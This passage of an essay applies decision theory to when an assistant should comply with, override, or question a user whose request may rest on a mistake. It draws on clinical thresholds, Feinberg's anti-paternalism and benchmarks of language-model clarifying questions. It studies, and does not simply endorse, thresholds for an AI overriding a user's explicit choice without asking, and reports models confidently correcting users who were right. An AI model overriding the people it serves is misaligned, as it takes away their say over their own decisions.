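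Charoenphakdee and colleagues also show that two ordinary yes-or-no classifiers, one for each threshold, are enough to follow Chow's rule. If c is 0.2, for example, the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so a classifier only has to determine that it is above 0.8. An assistant helping Fred likewise only has to determine whether p is above 0.20 and whether it is above 0.93, so a rough estimate of p is often enough. Changing the assumptions about how many people want box A, or how well informed they are, can move p from 0.86 to 0.56 or 0.30, but the assistant should ask at all three values. Accuracy matters most when p is near a threshold or the assistant cannot ask.

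The analogy is weaker for what happens after the classifier declines. Chow's rule represents everything that follows as one fixed loss, regardless of who handles the example next. But an assistant that asks Fred a question still has to interpret his answer and choose a box.

### Treat, test or withhold

Doctors face the same three options when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer first derived a threshold for treating when no further test is available. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If B is L_C and H is L_O, this is the two-way rule, and Fred's numbers give a threshold of 0.75.

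*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds the option of a test and recommends withholding treatment below a "testing" threshold, treating without a test above a "test-treatment" threshold, and testing in between. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) presents a simpler version that leaves out the cost of testing. Its two thresholds come entirely from the test's errors, so a faultless test would be worth doing at any probability of disease between 0 and 1. De Rooij and colleagues note that an expensive or harmful test may not be worth doing for a patient barely above the testing threshold. Fred's answers are assumed to be faultless, so only the cost of asking limits the ask region.

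Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that doctors test too little when they treat a graded test result as a plain yes or no. An assistant could similarly ask too few questions. The answer "Box A, I suppose" contains more information than "box A" alone, and an assistant that ignores the hesitation will underestimate what it can learn by asking.

In tuberculosis treatment, health workers' own thresholds don't match the calculated ones. De Rooij and colleagues review studies that asked health workers at what probability of disease they would start treatment, and also calculated a threshold from the harms and benefits. Sreeramareddy and colleagues found a typical stated threshold of 25% among 242 health workers in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, compared with calculated thresholds of 2% to 6%. In Rwanda, Basinga and colleagues found a stated threshold of 52.5% among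 28 health workers, compared with calculated thresholds of 3% to 12%.

A treatment threshold implies a ratio of losses. Someone who treats at 25% is acting as if a needless treatment were a third as bad as a missed case, while a threshold of 6% implies about a sixteenth. One explanation de Rooij and colleagues consider is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause by acting than about harm they allow by not acting, but the figures support this only in part. Including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9% in Rwanda, still far below the thresholds people stated, and slightly lowered it in the Asian study. Thresholds calculated from the workers' own estimates of each factor were close to those calculated from the published literature, which suggests that most of the gap arises when people combine the factors.

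A system like LookOut may therefore behave quite differently depending on whether the same person enters utilities or thresholds. Neither set is obviously right, because the calculation from utilities may leave out something the person cares about, and the person may be bad at judging where a threshold should be. A designer who has both sets can at least show the user where they conflict.

Djulbegovic and colleagues address the first possibility by adding a weight for how much a particular patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. In their formula, a patient who minds the treatment's harms twice as much has twice the threshold. They also warn against double counting, which happens when the outcomes that define the disease also go into the utilities. A designer could make a related mistake with Fred by raising L_O because assistants often misjudge what people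 want. That risk is already included in p, so L_O should measure only how bad a wrong override is when it happens.

### Whether a person's say can have a price

All of these models treat being overridden as a loss that a large enough gain can outweigh. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, defends a conception of autonomy that rules out this trade-off. He separates the capacity to govern oneself, which people have to different degrees, from the authority to do so, which he compares to a state's sovereignty over its territory. Within a person's own domain, that authority is absolute. Malm (2005), in *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy*, explains that a great harm to oneself doesn't justify even a little legal coercion, because for Feinberg "sovereignty is an all or nothing concept". On this view, if the choice of box is Fred's, we shouldn't look for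 a gain large enough to let someone else make it.

The objection is harder to dismiss when Fred is available to answer a question. Asking would then prevent any harm that overriding him would. If the assistant overrides him at p = 0.94, it accepts a 6% chance of denying him the box he really wants, only to spare him an interruption.

One reply is that L_O can include the loss of Fred's say, as the figure of 30 already does. If he cares about it more, L_O is higher. At L_O = 60 the upper threshold is 0.97, so the assistant should ask at p = 0.94. At L_O = 3,000 the threshold is 0.9993. This reply leaves the calculation unchanged and allows for differences in how much people mind. But it means that the authority is not absolute, since for any finite L_O there is some probability below 1 at which the assistant may override without asking.

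It also leaves out part of the complaint, because L_O applies only when the request was sound. A sovereign Fred could object even if the assistant guessed correctly, because the decision was his to make. We can add this as a loss s from being overridden when the request is mistaken, which replaces the 0 for λ_PP in Yao's table. With s = 1, the upper threshold rises from 0.93 to 0.97. With s = 2, equal to the loss from asking a question, it reaches 1. So if Fred minds being correctly overridden as much as he minds being interrupted, that is enough to rule out overriding him while he can be asked, without giving his say infinite value. If he can't be reached, s = 2 only moves the two-way threshold from 0.75 to 0.79, and the assistant should still override at p = 0.86.

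A stricter reply rules out overriding without consent, whatever the expected losses. This sets the upper threshold at 1 and leaves the lower one at 0.20. While Fred can answer, the rule adds little to the expected loss. At p = 0.94 the assistant asks, with a loss of 2 instead of 1.8, and even when it is certain of the mistake, the rule adds only the loss of 2 from asking. When Fred can't answer, the assistant has to comply however sure it is. At p = 0.86 its expected loss is then 8.6 instead of 4.2, and it would have to comply even if box A held something deadly. An assistant that could wait, or refuse to hand over either box, would have options that the table doesn't include.

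Feinberg's own position is less strict about mistakes. He was writing about the state's use of force, and he protects voluntary conduct. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he accepts that preventing people from harming themselves through conduct that is not substantially voluntary is always a good reason to prohibit it. For example, a man who drinks petrol because he thinks it is gin hasn't voluntarily drunk petrol. A request that rests on a false belief may therefore fall outside the protected domain, in which case overriding it would not violate that domain.

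But the assistant doesn't know which kind of request it has. At p = 0.94, there is a 6% chance that Fred's choice is fully informed and that overriding it would violate an absolute right. If no such chance is acceptable, the assistant is almost never allowed to override, because p is almost never exactly 1. If a chance of up to 5% is acceptable, the threshold for overriding is 0.95. This threshold no longer depends on the losses, so it would be the same for an empty box and a poisoned one.

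Consent given in advance avoids some of this. Feinberg notes that a sovereign can delegate authority without giving up any of its own. Fred could tell the assistant, "If I'm obviously wrong about where something is, just bring me the thing", and could withdraw that permission whenever he liked. The assistant would then be acting on his authority when it overrode him within the threshold he had set. But he has to anticipate the situation, and the tuberculosis studies suggest that the threshold he names may be far from the one his values imply.

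## What a clarifying question is worth

If Fred's answers are always true, the assistant should ask him whenever p is between 0.20 and 0.93. If an answer may be wrong or irrelevant, the assistant has to work out how much it would help and compare that with the loss from asking. Decision theorists measure the help as the value of information, which is the expected loss of the best action now minus the expected loss of the best action after the answer. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed methods of this kind for the economic analysis of sampling in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Dong and colleagues take the measure from that book and from Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966).

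With L(a) for the loss from action a, y for a possible answer and E for an expected value, the formula is:

value of a question = min_a E[L(a)] − Σ_y P(y) × min_a E[L(a) | y]

The assistant finds the best action for each possible answer and weights that action's expected loss by the answer's probability. It then subtracts the cost c.

At p = 0.70, the best action without asking is to hand over box A, with an expected loss of 7. An answer that always revealed whether the request was mistaken would reduce the loss to 0, so it is worth 7. Asking adds a loss of 2, which leaves a net gain of 5. The 7 is the value of perfect information, and no other question about the request can be worth more. This limit is 4.2 at p = 0.86 and 1.8 at p = 0.94.

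### Why a free answer cannot hurt

Suppose asking a question adds no loss and is equally likely to move p from 0.70 up to 0.90 or down to 0.50. (The possible new values have to average out to the old one, because if the assistant could predict which way p would move on average, it should have moved p already.) If the assistant ignores the answer and hands over box A regardless, its expected loss is 9 half the time and 5 half the time, which averages 7, the same as before. But at 0.90, handing over box B has an expected loss of only 3. Switching boxes in that case lowers the average to 4, so the question is worth 3. Since the assistant can always ignore the answer, asking such a question can't raise its expected loss.

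In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms gives the general proof, taken from a 1967 paper by I. J. Good, and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. Skyrms also shows that the gain is zero if every answer leads to the same action. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, express this as a threshold on p for choosing between two actions. A question is worth nothing if p ends up on the same side of the threshold whatever the answer. In Fred's case the threshold without asking is 0.75, so a question that could only move p from 0.70 to 0.74 or 0.66 would leave him with box A either way.

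The proof assumes that asking doesn't change the facts. In Skyrms's counterexample, taken from a film, Costello has to keep a match dry and assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. The proof also assumes that the reasoner will draw the right conclusion from the answer and act on it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version for an assistant that comes up with a few candidate actions after hearing the answer and takes the best one. Suppose each candidate has a 20% chance of being the wrong box, and losses range from 0 to 30. Their upper bound on the average loss from such errors is 6 if the assistant considers one candidate and 1.2 if it considers two. A question worth 5.4 to an ideal reasoner is therefore certain to help if the assistant considers two candidates, but may not help if it considers one.

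### Confirming the request or disclosing the fact

Fred will say yes to "Are you sure you want box A?" whether he is mistaken or wants the box for its carving. His answer leaves p at 0.70, so the question is worth 0 and asking it gives a net loss of 2.

Confirmation questions do catch slips of the tongue. By the earlier figures, about 3 in every 100 people who ask for box A know that the diamond is in box B and misspoke. If they all correct themselves when asked, the question is worth 0.3, still much less than the penalty for asking it.

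To calculate the value of a question, the assistant needs to predict how a mistaken person would answer. An assistant that expects Fred to name whichever box would serve him best will value the confirming question at 7, as if the answer were perfect, and will take "yes" as proof that the request is sound. If Fred would say "yes" even when mistaken, asking at p = 0.70 adds 2 to the loss without changing the decision. At p = 0.86 the result is worse. Without asking, the assistant would have overridden him, with an expected loss of 4.2. After his "yes" it hands over box A, and the expected loss is 8.6 plus the 2 for asking. Good's theorem doesn't apply to this assistant because it draws the wrong conclusion from his answer.

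The assistant can instead put the missing fact into the question: "I think the diamond is in box B; do you still want A?" This gives Fred a reason to change his answer only if he wanted the diamond rather than the box itself. Some people will still answer wrongly, so suppose that 90% of those with a mistaken request switch to box B and 90% of those with a sound one stay with box A. If the assistant follows their answers, it wrongly complies in 7% of cases (a tenth of 70%) and wrongly overrides in 3% (a tenth of 30%). Its expected loss is 0.07 × 10 + 0.03 × 30, or 1.6. The question is therefore worth 7 − 1.6 = 5.4, or 3.4 after subtracting the loss of 2 from asking.

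The programmer in the example from Ruan and colleagues would probably confirm the request to reinstall the package, but might reconsider after learning that it is already installed. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), a study of what service agents disclose to users, has a category for such corrections, as when a user mentions "my cancelled order" and the agent explains that the order was delivered. The paper counts information as relevant only if it would change or enable the user's next action, which is close to requiring that the information have value in the sense used here.

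A disclosure can be a statement instead of a question. The OpenAI rule quoted in *SpecEval* also suggests that it may be better to replace a trivial question with a stated assumption that the user can correct. But people can only correct an assumption if they can see that it's wrong. If Fred is mistaken about what's in the boxes, he won't correct "I'm assuming you want box A", but he can object to "I'm assuming you want the diamond, so I'll bring box B" if he wants the carving.

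### Questions about the goal and about the grounds

The assistant could also ask what Fred wants, or why he believes what he does. Which question is more useful depends on where the assistant's doubt comes from. At p = 0.70, it assigns a 10% chance to the diamond being in box A. Of every 100 people who ask for box A in that situation, about 70 are mistaken, 17 want the diamond and are right that it is in box A, and 13 want the box itself.

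Asking "Is it the diamond you're after?" identifies the 13 people who want the box. Of the other 87, 70 made a mistaken request, so overriding is now best, though it wrongs the 17 whose request was right. Averaged over all 100 people, the loss is 17 × 30 / 100 = 5.1, and the question is worth 1.9.

The assistant can also ask about the grounds for Fred's belief: "Have you seen the diamond in box A today?" Suppose 13 of the 17 who are right have seen it there today and nobody else has. The assistant can safely comply with those 13. It overrides everyone else, which wrongs the other 4 who are right and the separate group of 13 who want the box, so this question is also worth 1.9.

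| Question, at p = 0.70 | Worth | After the cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure you want box A?" (no slips) | 0 | −2 |
| "Is it the diamond you're after?" | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| "Have you seen the diamond in box A today?" | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| "I think the diamond is in box B; do you still want A?" (90% answer correctly) | 5.4 | 3.4 |

If the assistant is certain that the diamond is in box B, p is 0.86 and asking about the goal is worth the full 4.2, because the answer tells it everything it needs to know. Asking whether Fred has seen the diamond in box A is worth nothing, because he can't have. So an assistant that is sure of the facts should ask about the goal, and one that doubts its own information has more reason to ask how Fred knows. The value of a goal question also depends on when the answer comes. In one set of tests in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues,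 2026), telling an agent the goal a tenth of the way through a task helped greatly, but telling it 70% of the way through didn't help at all.

One advantage of asking about goals or grounds, rather than disclosing the fact, is that the assistant doesn't have to assert anything that might be false.

### Why reducing uncertainty is not the same as being useful

Many systems choose questions by information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. It is usually measured in bits, and learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true provides one bit. Suppose the assistant knows that Fred got his false belief from either an old label or his sister, with equal probability. Asking which it was would provide one bit about Fred's beliefs, but he should get box B either way, so the answer is worth nothing.

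The amount of information an answer provides and its value can rank questions differently, even when the question asks exactly what the assistant needs to know. A perfect answer about whether the request is mistaken provides the most information at p = 0.50, where it gives one bit and is worth 5. At p = 0.75 it gives only 0.81 bits but is worth 7.5. There is less uncertainty to remove at 0.75 but more expected loss, because the assistant is close to overriding people and wrong overrides cause large losses.

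Information gain also doesn't depend on the stakes. If all of Fred's losses were a hundred times larger, a perfect answer would provide the same number of bits but be worth a hundred times as much. Dong and colleagues make this criticism of methods that keep asking until the model is confident enough.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. They replace the reward for serving the user well with the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the user's true intent. If asking also carries no penalty and acting reveals nothing, a question's value equals its information gain. So an assistant that maximises information gain acts as if it were rewarded only for predicting what Fred wants, not for handing him the right box. In their experiments, such an assistant usually asked more questions without giving better answers.

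### Looking only one question ahead

At p = 0.70, neither the goal question nor the grounds question is worth its cost of 2. An assistant that considers one question at a time, and cannot use the disclosing question, will therefore ask neither and hand over box A, with an expected loss of 7. If it asks both, it identifies the 13 people who want the box and the 13 who have seen the diamond in it. Only 4 of the remaining 74 have a sound request, so overriding all 74 reduces the expected loss to 1.2. Asking both questions therefore saves 5.8, at a cost of 4. If the assistant skips the grounds question whenever Fred says he wants the box, the average cost falls to about 3.7 and the net gain is about 2.1.

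The two questions are worth more together than separately because the first answer mostly just makes overriding the better choice. Initially, 30 people in 100 would suffer from a wrong override, which is too many to risk. Identifying 13 of them lowers the risk enough to make overriding slightly better than complying. After that, each further person the assistant identifies avoids a full loss of 30, so the other question is worth 3.9 instead of 1.9.

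Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that the value of information need not have diminishing returns, because it may take several observations to convince us to change our action. So choosing the best next observation each time isn't guaranteed to achieve at least about 63% of the best possible result, as it would be if returns always diminished.

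Sometimes a single answer contains no relevant information. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives an example from logic, which we can adapt to Fred. The diamond started in box A, and two flatmates each had an even chance of moving it to the other box, so it is in box B if exactly one of them did. Hearing from one flatmate leaves the probability that it is in box B at one half, but hearing from both reveals where it is.

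Considering every sequence of questions is impractical because the number of sequences grows exponentially. When no single observation has a positive net value, Heckerman and colleagues propose ranking the observations by net value, then testing the best two together, the best three, and so on. If any of these groups has a positive net value, the system makes the first observation in the ranking and recalculates. This method would find the useful pair in Fred's case, but it can miss other useful groups because it doesn't try every combination.

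It is less clear how often the shortcut causes trouble. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which looking one step ahead did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. Dong and colleagues look one question ahead, as do Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who list this as a limitation of their method. Mistaken requests may be a harder case than ambiguous ones, because the assistant often has to learn both what Fred wants and which of them is right about the diamond.

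### Careless and swayed answers

When the assistant discloses the fact, two kinds of wrong answer are possible. Fred may be mistaken but insist on box A, perhaps because he isn't listening or doesn't believe the assistant. Or he may have a sound request and give way. If d is the share of mistaken people who insist and s is the share of people with sound requests who give way, the expected loss from asking and then doing what the person says is:

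c + p × d × L_C + (1 − p) × s × L_O

When s and d are both 0.1 and p = 0.70, the total loss from asking is 3.6, which is the loss of 1.6 plus the penalty of 2 for asking. Comparing this total with the losses from complying and overriding gives new thresholds.

| Answers to the disclosing question | Comply if p is below | Override if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 20% of mistaken people insist on box A | 0.25 | 0.88 |
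| 20% of people with sound requests give way | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Both, at 10% | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Both, at 20% | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Both, at 40% (never ask) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Wrong answers shrink the ask region from both ends. If the two error rates are equal, the region disappears once about 37% of answers are wrong. People who drop a sound request when questioned mostly affect the lower threshold, because at low values of p nearly everyone the assistant questions has a sound request. At p = 0.30, complying has an expected loss of 3, while asking has an expected loss of 6.2 if a fifth of people with sound requests drop them.

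An uninformative reply does less harm than a wrong one, because the assistant can tell that it has learned nothing and does what it would have done without asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their assistant with a simulated user who answered a fifth of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." If Fred does that a fifth of the time and otherwise answers correctly, the ask region runs from 0.25 to 0.92, only slightly narrower than with perfect answers.

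Being swayed is most likely to be a problem when the assistant is wrong about the facts. If everyone who wants the diamond among the 100 people at p = 0.70 believes whatever the assistant tells them, the 70 who are mistaken correctly switch to box B. But the 17 who were right about box A also switch, and the assistant gives them an empty box. Only the 13 who want the box keep their original request. The goal question produces the same groups, so the disclosing question is worth 1.9 instead of 5.4 and is no longer worth asking. A deferential Fred's answer can show what he wants, but his agreement is not evidence that the assistant is right about where the diamond is.

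Before asking, the assistant put the chance that the diamond was in box A at about 18%. If a deferential Fred answers "B, then", that chance should barely change, because he is only repeating the assistant's own opinion. An assistant that counts his agreement as independent support will also become too sure of itself.

*Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking the assumptions behind questions poorly makes language models worse at answering questions in general. In one of its procedures, when a model decides that a question contains a false assumption, the next instruction states this as fact and asks for an explanation of what the false assumption is. If the model was mistaken, it can therefore end up confidently correcting someone who was right.

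One way to reduce this risk is for the assistant to ask Fred what he knows before telling him what it thinks. The participants' instructions in *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people working with an AI assistant that could be wrong, contain similar advice. Some participants had found it helpful to get specific facts and definitions before asking for help with the whole question, and felt that this kept them from being primed to believe false answers, though their impression doesn't show that it worked. If the assistant first asks Fred whether he has seen the diamond in box A today, 13 of the 17 people who are right will say yes before it can mislead them, and it can comply without disclosing anything. It then asks the others the disclosing question. Even if they all defer to it, the two questions together have a net value of about 2.1, compared with −0.1 for disclosing the fact straight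 away.

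## Language-model assistants that calculate whether to ask

The calculations for Fred start from a short list of possibilities with known probabilities. A real assistant has neither, because a request in ordinary language can mean many things and nobody has counted how often people mean each one. In recent systems, a language model suggests what the user might want, estimates how likely each possibility is and predicts how the user would answer a question. A program then combines these estimates to decide whether to ask.

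Ranking clarifying questions by their expected value goes back to *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018). The paper scores a question by estimating how useful each possible answer would be and weighting that by the answer's probability. In its example, someone asks a forum for help with the operating system Ubuntu without saying which version they have. It would be good to ask for the version and bad to ask for the make of their wifi card, because the make is unlikely to matter. Asking whether they have a specific version on a specific type of processor is also bad, because the answer will probably be "no", which rules out very little.

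Rao and Daumé trained their system on about 62,000 forum posts, each paired with a question that a reader had asked and the answer it got. For each of 500 other posts, two experts each picked the best of ten candidate questions. The two seldom chose the same one, but each usually thought the other's choice was acceptable, so a system doesn't need to find a single best question. The system only ranks questions. It doesn't account for the drawbacks of asking and has no option to act without asking, so it can't decide whether to ask.

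### From a request to a decision

Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. add both, and their systems follow broadly the same steps. Suppose that, when Fred makes his ambiguous request for "the left-hand box", handing over the wrong box has a loss of 10 and asking him which one he means has a loss of 2.

1. The language model lists what Fred might mean, which is the box on his left or the box on the assistant's left.
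2. It gives each possibility a weight, say 0.6 and 0.4.
3. It proposes some questions, such as "Your left or mine?" and "Do you need it today?"
4. For each question, it supposes that each possibility is true in turn and predicts what Fred would say.
5. It works out new weights for each predicted answer. An answer to the first question would settle what Fred meant, but an answer to the second would leave the weights at 0.6 and 0.4.
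6. It finds the best action after each answer and averages the expected losses. The first question lowers the expected loss from 4 to 0, and the second leaves it at 4.
7. It subtracts the cost of asking. The first question has a net value of 2, so the assistant asks it. If no question had a positive net value, the assistant would act.

After a real answer, the assistant updates the weights and repeats the steps. If the weights had started at 0.9 and 0.1, the first question would have been worth only 1, and the assistant would have handed over the box on Fred's left without asking.

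The two systems get their weights differently. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the possibilities are usually fixed in advance, such as a list of diseases, and the language model assigns each a probability. They allow only questions with a few set answers, so that the program can go through every answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the model write its own list of interpretations. For question answering, it lists up to five and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation, and the program scales the ratings to add up to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid the alternative of calculating how probable the user's exact words are under each interpretation, because typos and text length often distort the result.

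### Tests against tuned confidence thresholds

A simpler assistant asks questions until its confidence reaches a fixed level, such as 90%. Dong and colleagues compared their method with this rule, with asking a fixed number of questions, with asking none, and with telling the model to ask when it felt unsure. They used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, on four tasks:

- guessing which of 100 animals someone has in mind, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess
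- diagnosing which of 15 diseases a patient has, with a reward of 10
- predicting which of three flights a user will prefer, given five of their earlier choices
- buying a product online from a request with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt"

Two examples show why the reward matters. In the animal game, the confidence rule needed 17 questions to reach 90% confidence that the animal was an alpaca. The value-of-information method stopped after about eight, at 55%, because the next question was no longer worth its cost of 0.05, and its guess was also right. In the diagnosis, the confidence rule stopped at question 9, when the model was 90% sure of irritable bowel syndrome. The reward was 10, so removing the remaining 10% chance of error could have been worth up to 1, and the value-of-information method estimated the next question's value at 0.70. It continued to question 13 and reached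 the correct diagnosis, constipation.

Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They appear to count near ties as matches. With GPT-4.1, for example, the method scored 14.14 on the guessing and diagnosis tasks, while always asking 20 questions scored 14.40. The method's largest lead was 1.36 points, in a test that varied the penalty per question for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These scores combine ten animal games with one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20 before subtracting the penalties for questions.

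| Cost of a question | Value-of-information method | Best tuned alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) | −0.96 |

The size of the lead is uncertain, because another set of results in the same paper, for the same model, tasks and cost of 0.05, shows a lead of only 0.26. The last two rows also show losses. An assistant with accurate estimates asks only when it expects a net gain, so on average it should never do worse than an assistant that asks nothing. At a cost of 0.20 this one did worse, so it overestimated what its questions were worth. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

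The clearest advantage of the value-of-information method is that it didn't need tuning for each setting. The best confidence level changed with the task and the penalty for asking, so a designer would have to find it again each time. But the value-of-information method still needs someone to supply the rewards and penalties. In these tests it was given the exact values used to score it, which a designer who isn't sure how much a question bothers the user won't have.

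### When the user can correct the assistant

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their method REVOIR and describe the situation as a "conversational assistance game". In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share one goal, but only the person fully knows what it is. In this version, the user makes a request, and the two then take turns. The assistant can ask a question, answer or act in the world. The reward is a measure of how well the outcome fits the user's hidden intent, minus penalties for making the user read questions, write replies or receive the wrong thing.

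In some versions of the game the assistant's first action ends the conversation. In others the user can either accept the result or correct it, in which case acting also provides information. REVOIR therefore compares two values:

value of acting = expected reward now + expected reward from acting again after a correction − expected cost of the correction

value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question − cost of the answer

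The assistant asks only if acting at once has a larger expected loss than asking. If Fred could return the wrong box, so that a mistake led to a total loss of 3 instead of 10, handing over the box on his left would have an expected loss of 1.2. That is less than the loss of 2 from asking, so the assistant would act at once.

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. A language model played the user and another graded the answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, answering immediately scored 0.495, and an assistant that had seen the right answer and put it in its own words scored 0.619. REVOIR scored between 0.537 and 0.553, depending on how many words the user was willing to read and write, so at best it closed just under half the gap. A version that maximised information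 gain asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54. An ordinary agent, prompted to reason and then choose between asking and answering, did about as well as REVOIR at its smallest word budget (0.541), but asked twice as many questions.

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when users could correct it. At the largest word budget, it asked 5.6 questions per conversation without corrections, and 2.6 questions with 1.3 corrections when they were possible. Total interruptions fell at six of the seven budgets. The ordinary agent asked more questions when corrections were possible (4.5 instead of 3.8), even though it was told that it could commit to an answer sooner.

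Making an ordinary agent think for longer didn't help it decide when to ask. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, it requested very few clarifications above the "low" setting, and its answers improved only a little, and not steadily. They suggest that the model spent the extra reasoning on writing a better answer instead of considering whether it needed to know more. Extra reasoning can't supply a fact that only the user knows, such as whose left Fred meant.

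Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, given some reasoning effort and no chance to ask questions, beat every method that asked them. Its answer to the Santa question named actors from five versions of the film, and the grading didn't penalise the extra length. An assistant can often cover every interpretation this way when it only has to provide information, but not when it has to hand over a single box.

The second test, ADAPT, used a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects, where the assistant had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose profiles were among the examples and 56% for new users. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples,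 REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but asked one eleventh as many questions. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could also ask while cooking.

A language model played the user in all these tests. To check the one used for CondAmbigQA, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's on 72 of 89 conversations. But the simulated user accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people found unsatisfactory, so it did not reliably detect bad answers.

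### Measuring whether a question was worth asking

In these systems a language model estimates how much a question is worth, and the estimate may be wrong. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark in which an optimisation program calculates that value exactly. It contains 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The assistant receives a request and a set of records, but the operator, the person it is planning for, knows some facts about the day that the assistant doesn't. For example, the records may allow a vehicle to return as late as 11:40 when it has to be back by 10:00.

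A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, up to 1. The value of a hidden fact h is then its regret:

regret(h) = min over plans of max(loss if h is false, loss if h is true)

Regret is the loss that is still possible under the safest plan when the assistant doesn't know whether h holds. If the same plan is best either way, the regret is 0. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best blend, so its regret is 0 once the other facts are known. The price of maltose changes the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

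The value of a fact also depends on what else the assistant knows. In one transport task, a 25-minute limit on rides has a regret of 0 for an assistant that knows only the records, and 0.141 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. An assistant that considers one fact at a time could therefore miss the limit, just as it would miss the two questions that are worth asking Fred only if it asks both.

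Many tasks also include "twins", facts that sound as important as the relevant ones but don't affect the plan. If one vehicle's return time matters, its twin might be another vehicle's return time. An assistant that reasons about its plan should mostly learn the relevant fact, while one that asks about everything will learn both.

Tang and colleagues tested four ordinary agents, none of which calculated the value of its questions. Between 5% and 28% of the agents' first plans were impossible to carry out when they had all the facts, compared with between 58% and 98% when they had to ask. Three of the four asked regularly, and they learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins before their first plan. On a group of 17 larger tasks, the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked 11 questions per task but showed no preference for the relevant facts, learning 37% of them and 39%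 of the twins.

The benchmark also gives a reason to doubt results from simulated users. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated operator withheld the fact in only 7% of its replies to wrong plans. Assistants that do well because simulated users correct them fully may do less well with real people, and this caution applies to REVOIR's results with corrections.

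Tang and colleagues propose an assistant that uses regret to choose its questions. But regret ignores probability, so it suits scoring questions afterwards better than choosing them. If the hidden fact is that Fred wants the diamond, the safest choice is box A, with a worst loss of 10, so the regret is 10 whatever p is. But the expected value of a perfect answer is never more than 7.5, and it falls to 0.1 when p is 0.01. An assistant that ranked questions by regret alone would use up its questions on remote possibilities. The assistant would also have to think of the hidden fact before it could calculate anything, whereas the benchmark's designers already knew it.

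### Training a model to ask

Another approach is to train a model to ask well, so it doesn't have to calculate whether to ask while the user waits. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour over many attempts. Its method, CIGAsk, rewards the model for a good final answer and adds separate rewards for what it asks and when it asks.

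A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply. The more the reply raises this probability, the larger the reward for the question. The reward for timing depends on whether the training data labels the request as ambiguous. If the request is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the request is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets no reward for not asking.

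Under the timing reward, asking earns 0.6q − 0.3 on average and not asking earns −0.3q, where q is the model's estimate of the probability that a request is ambiguous. Asking is therefore better when q is above one third. Unlike Fred's lower threshold of c / L_C, this threshold doesn't change with the stakes. The final-answer reward can shift it during training, but that reward measures only accuracy, so the model doesn't learn which errors do more harm.

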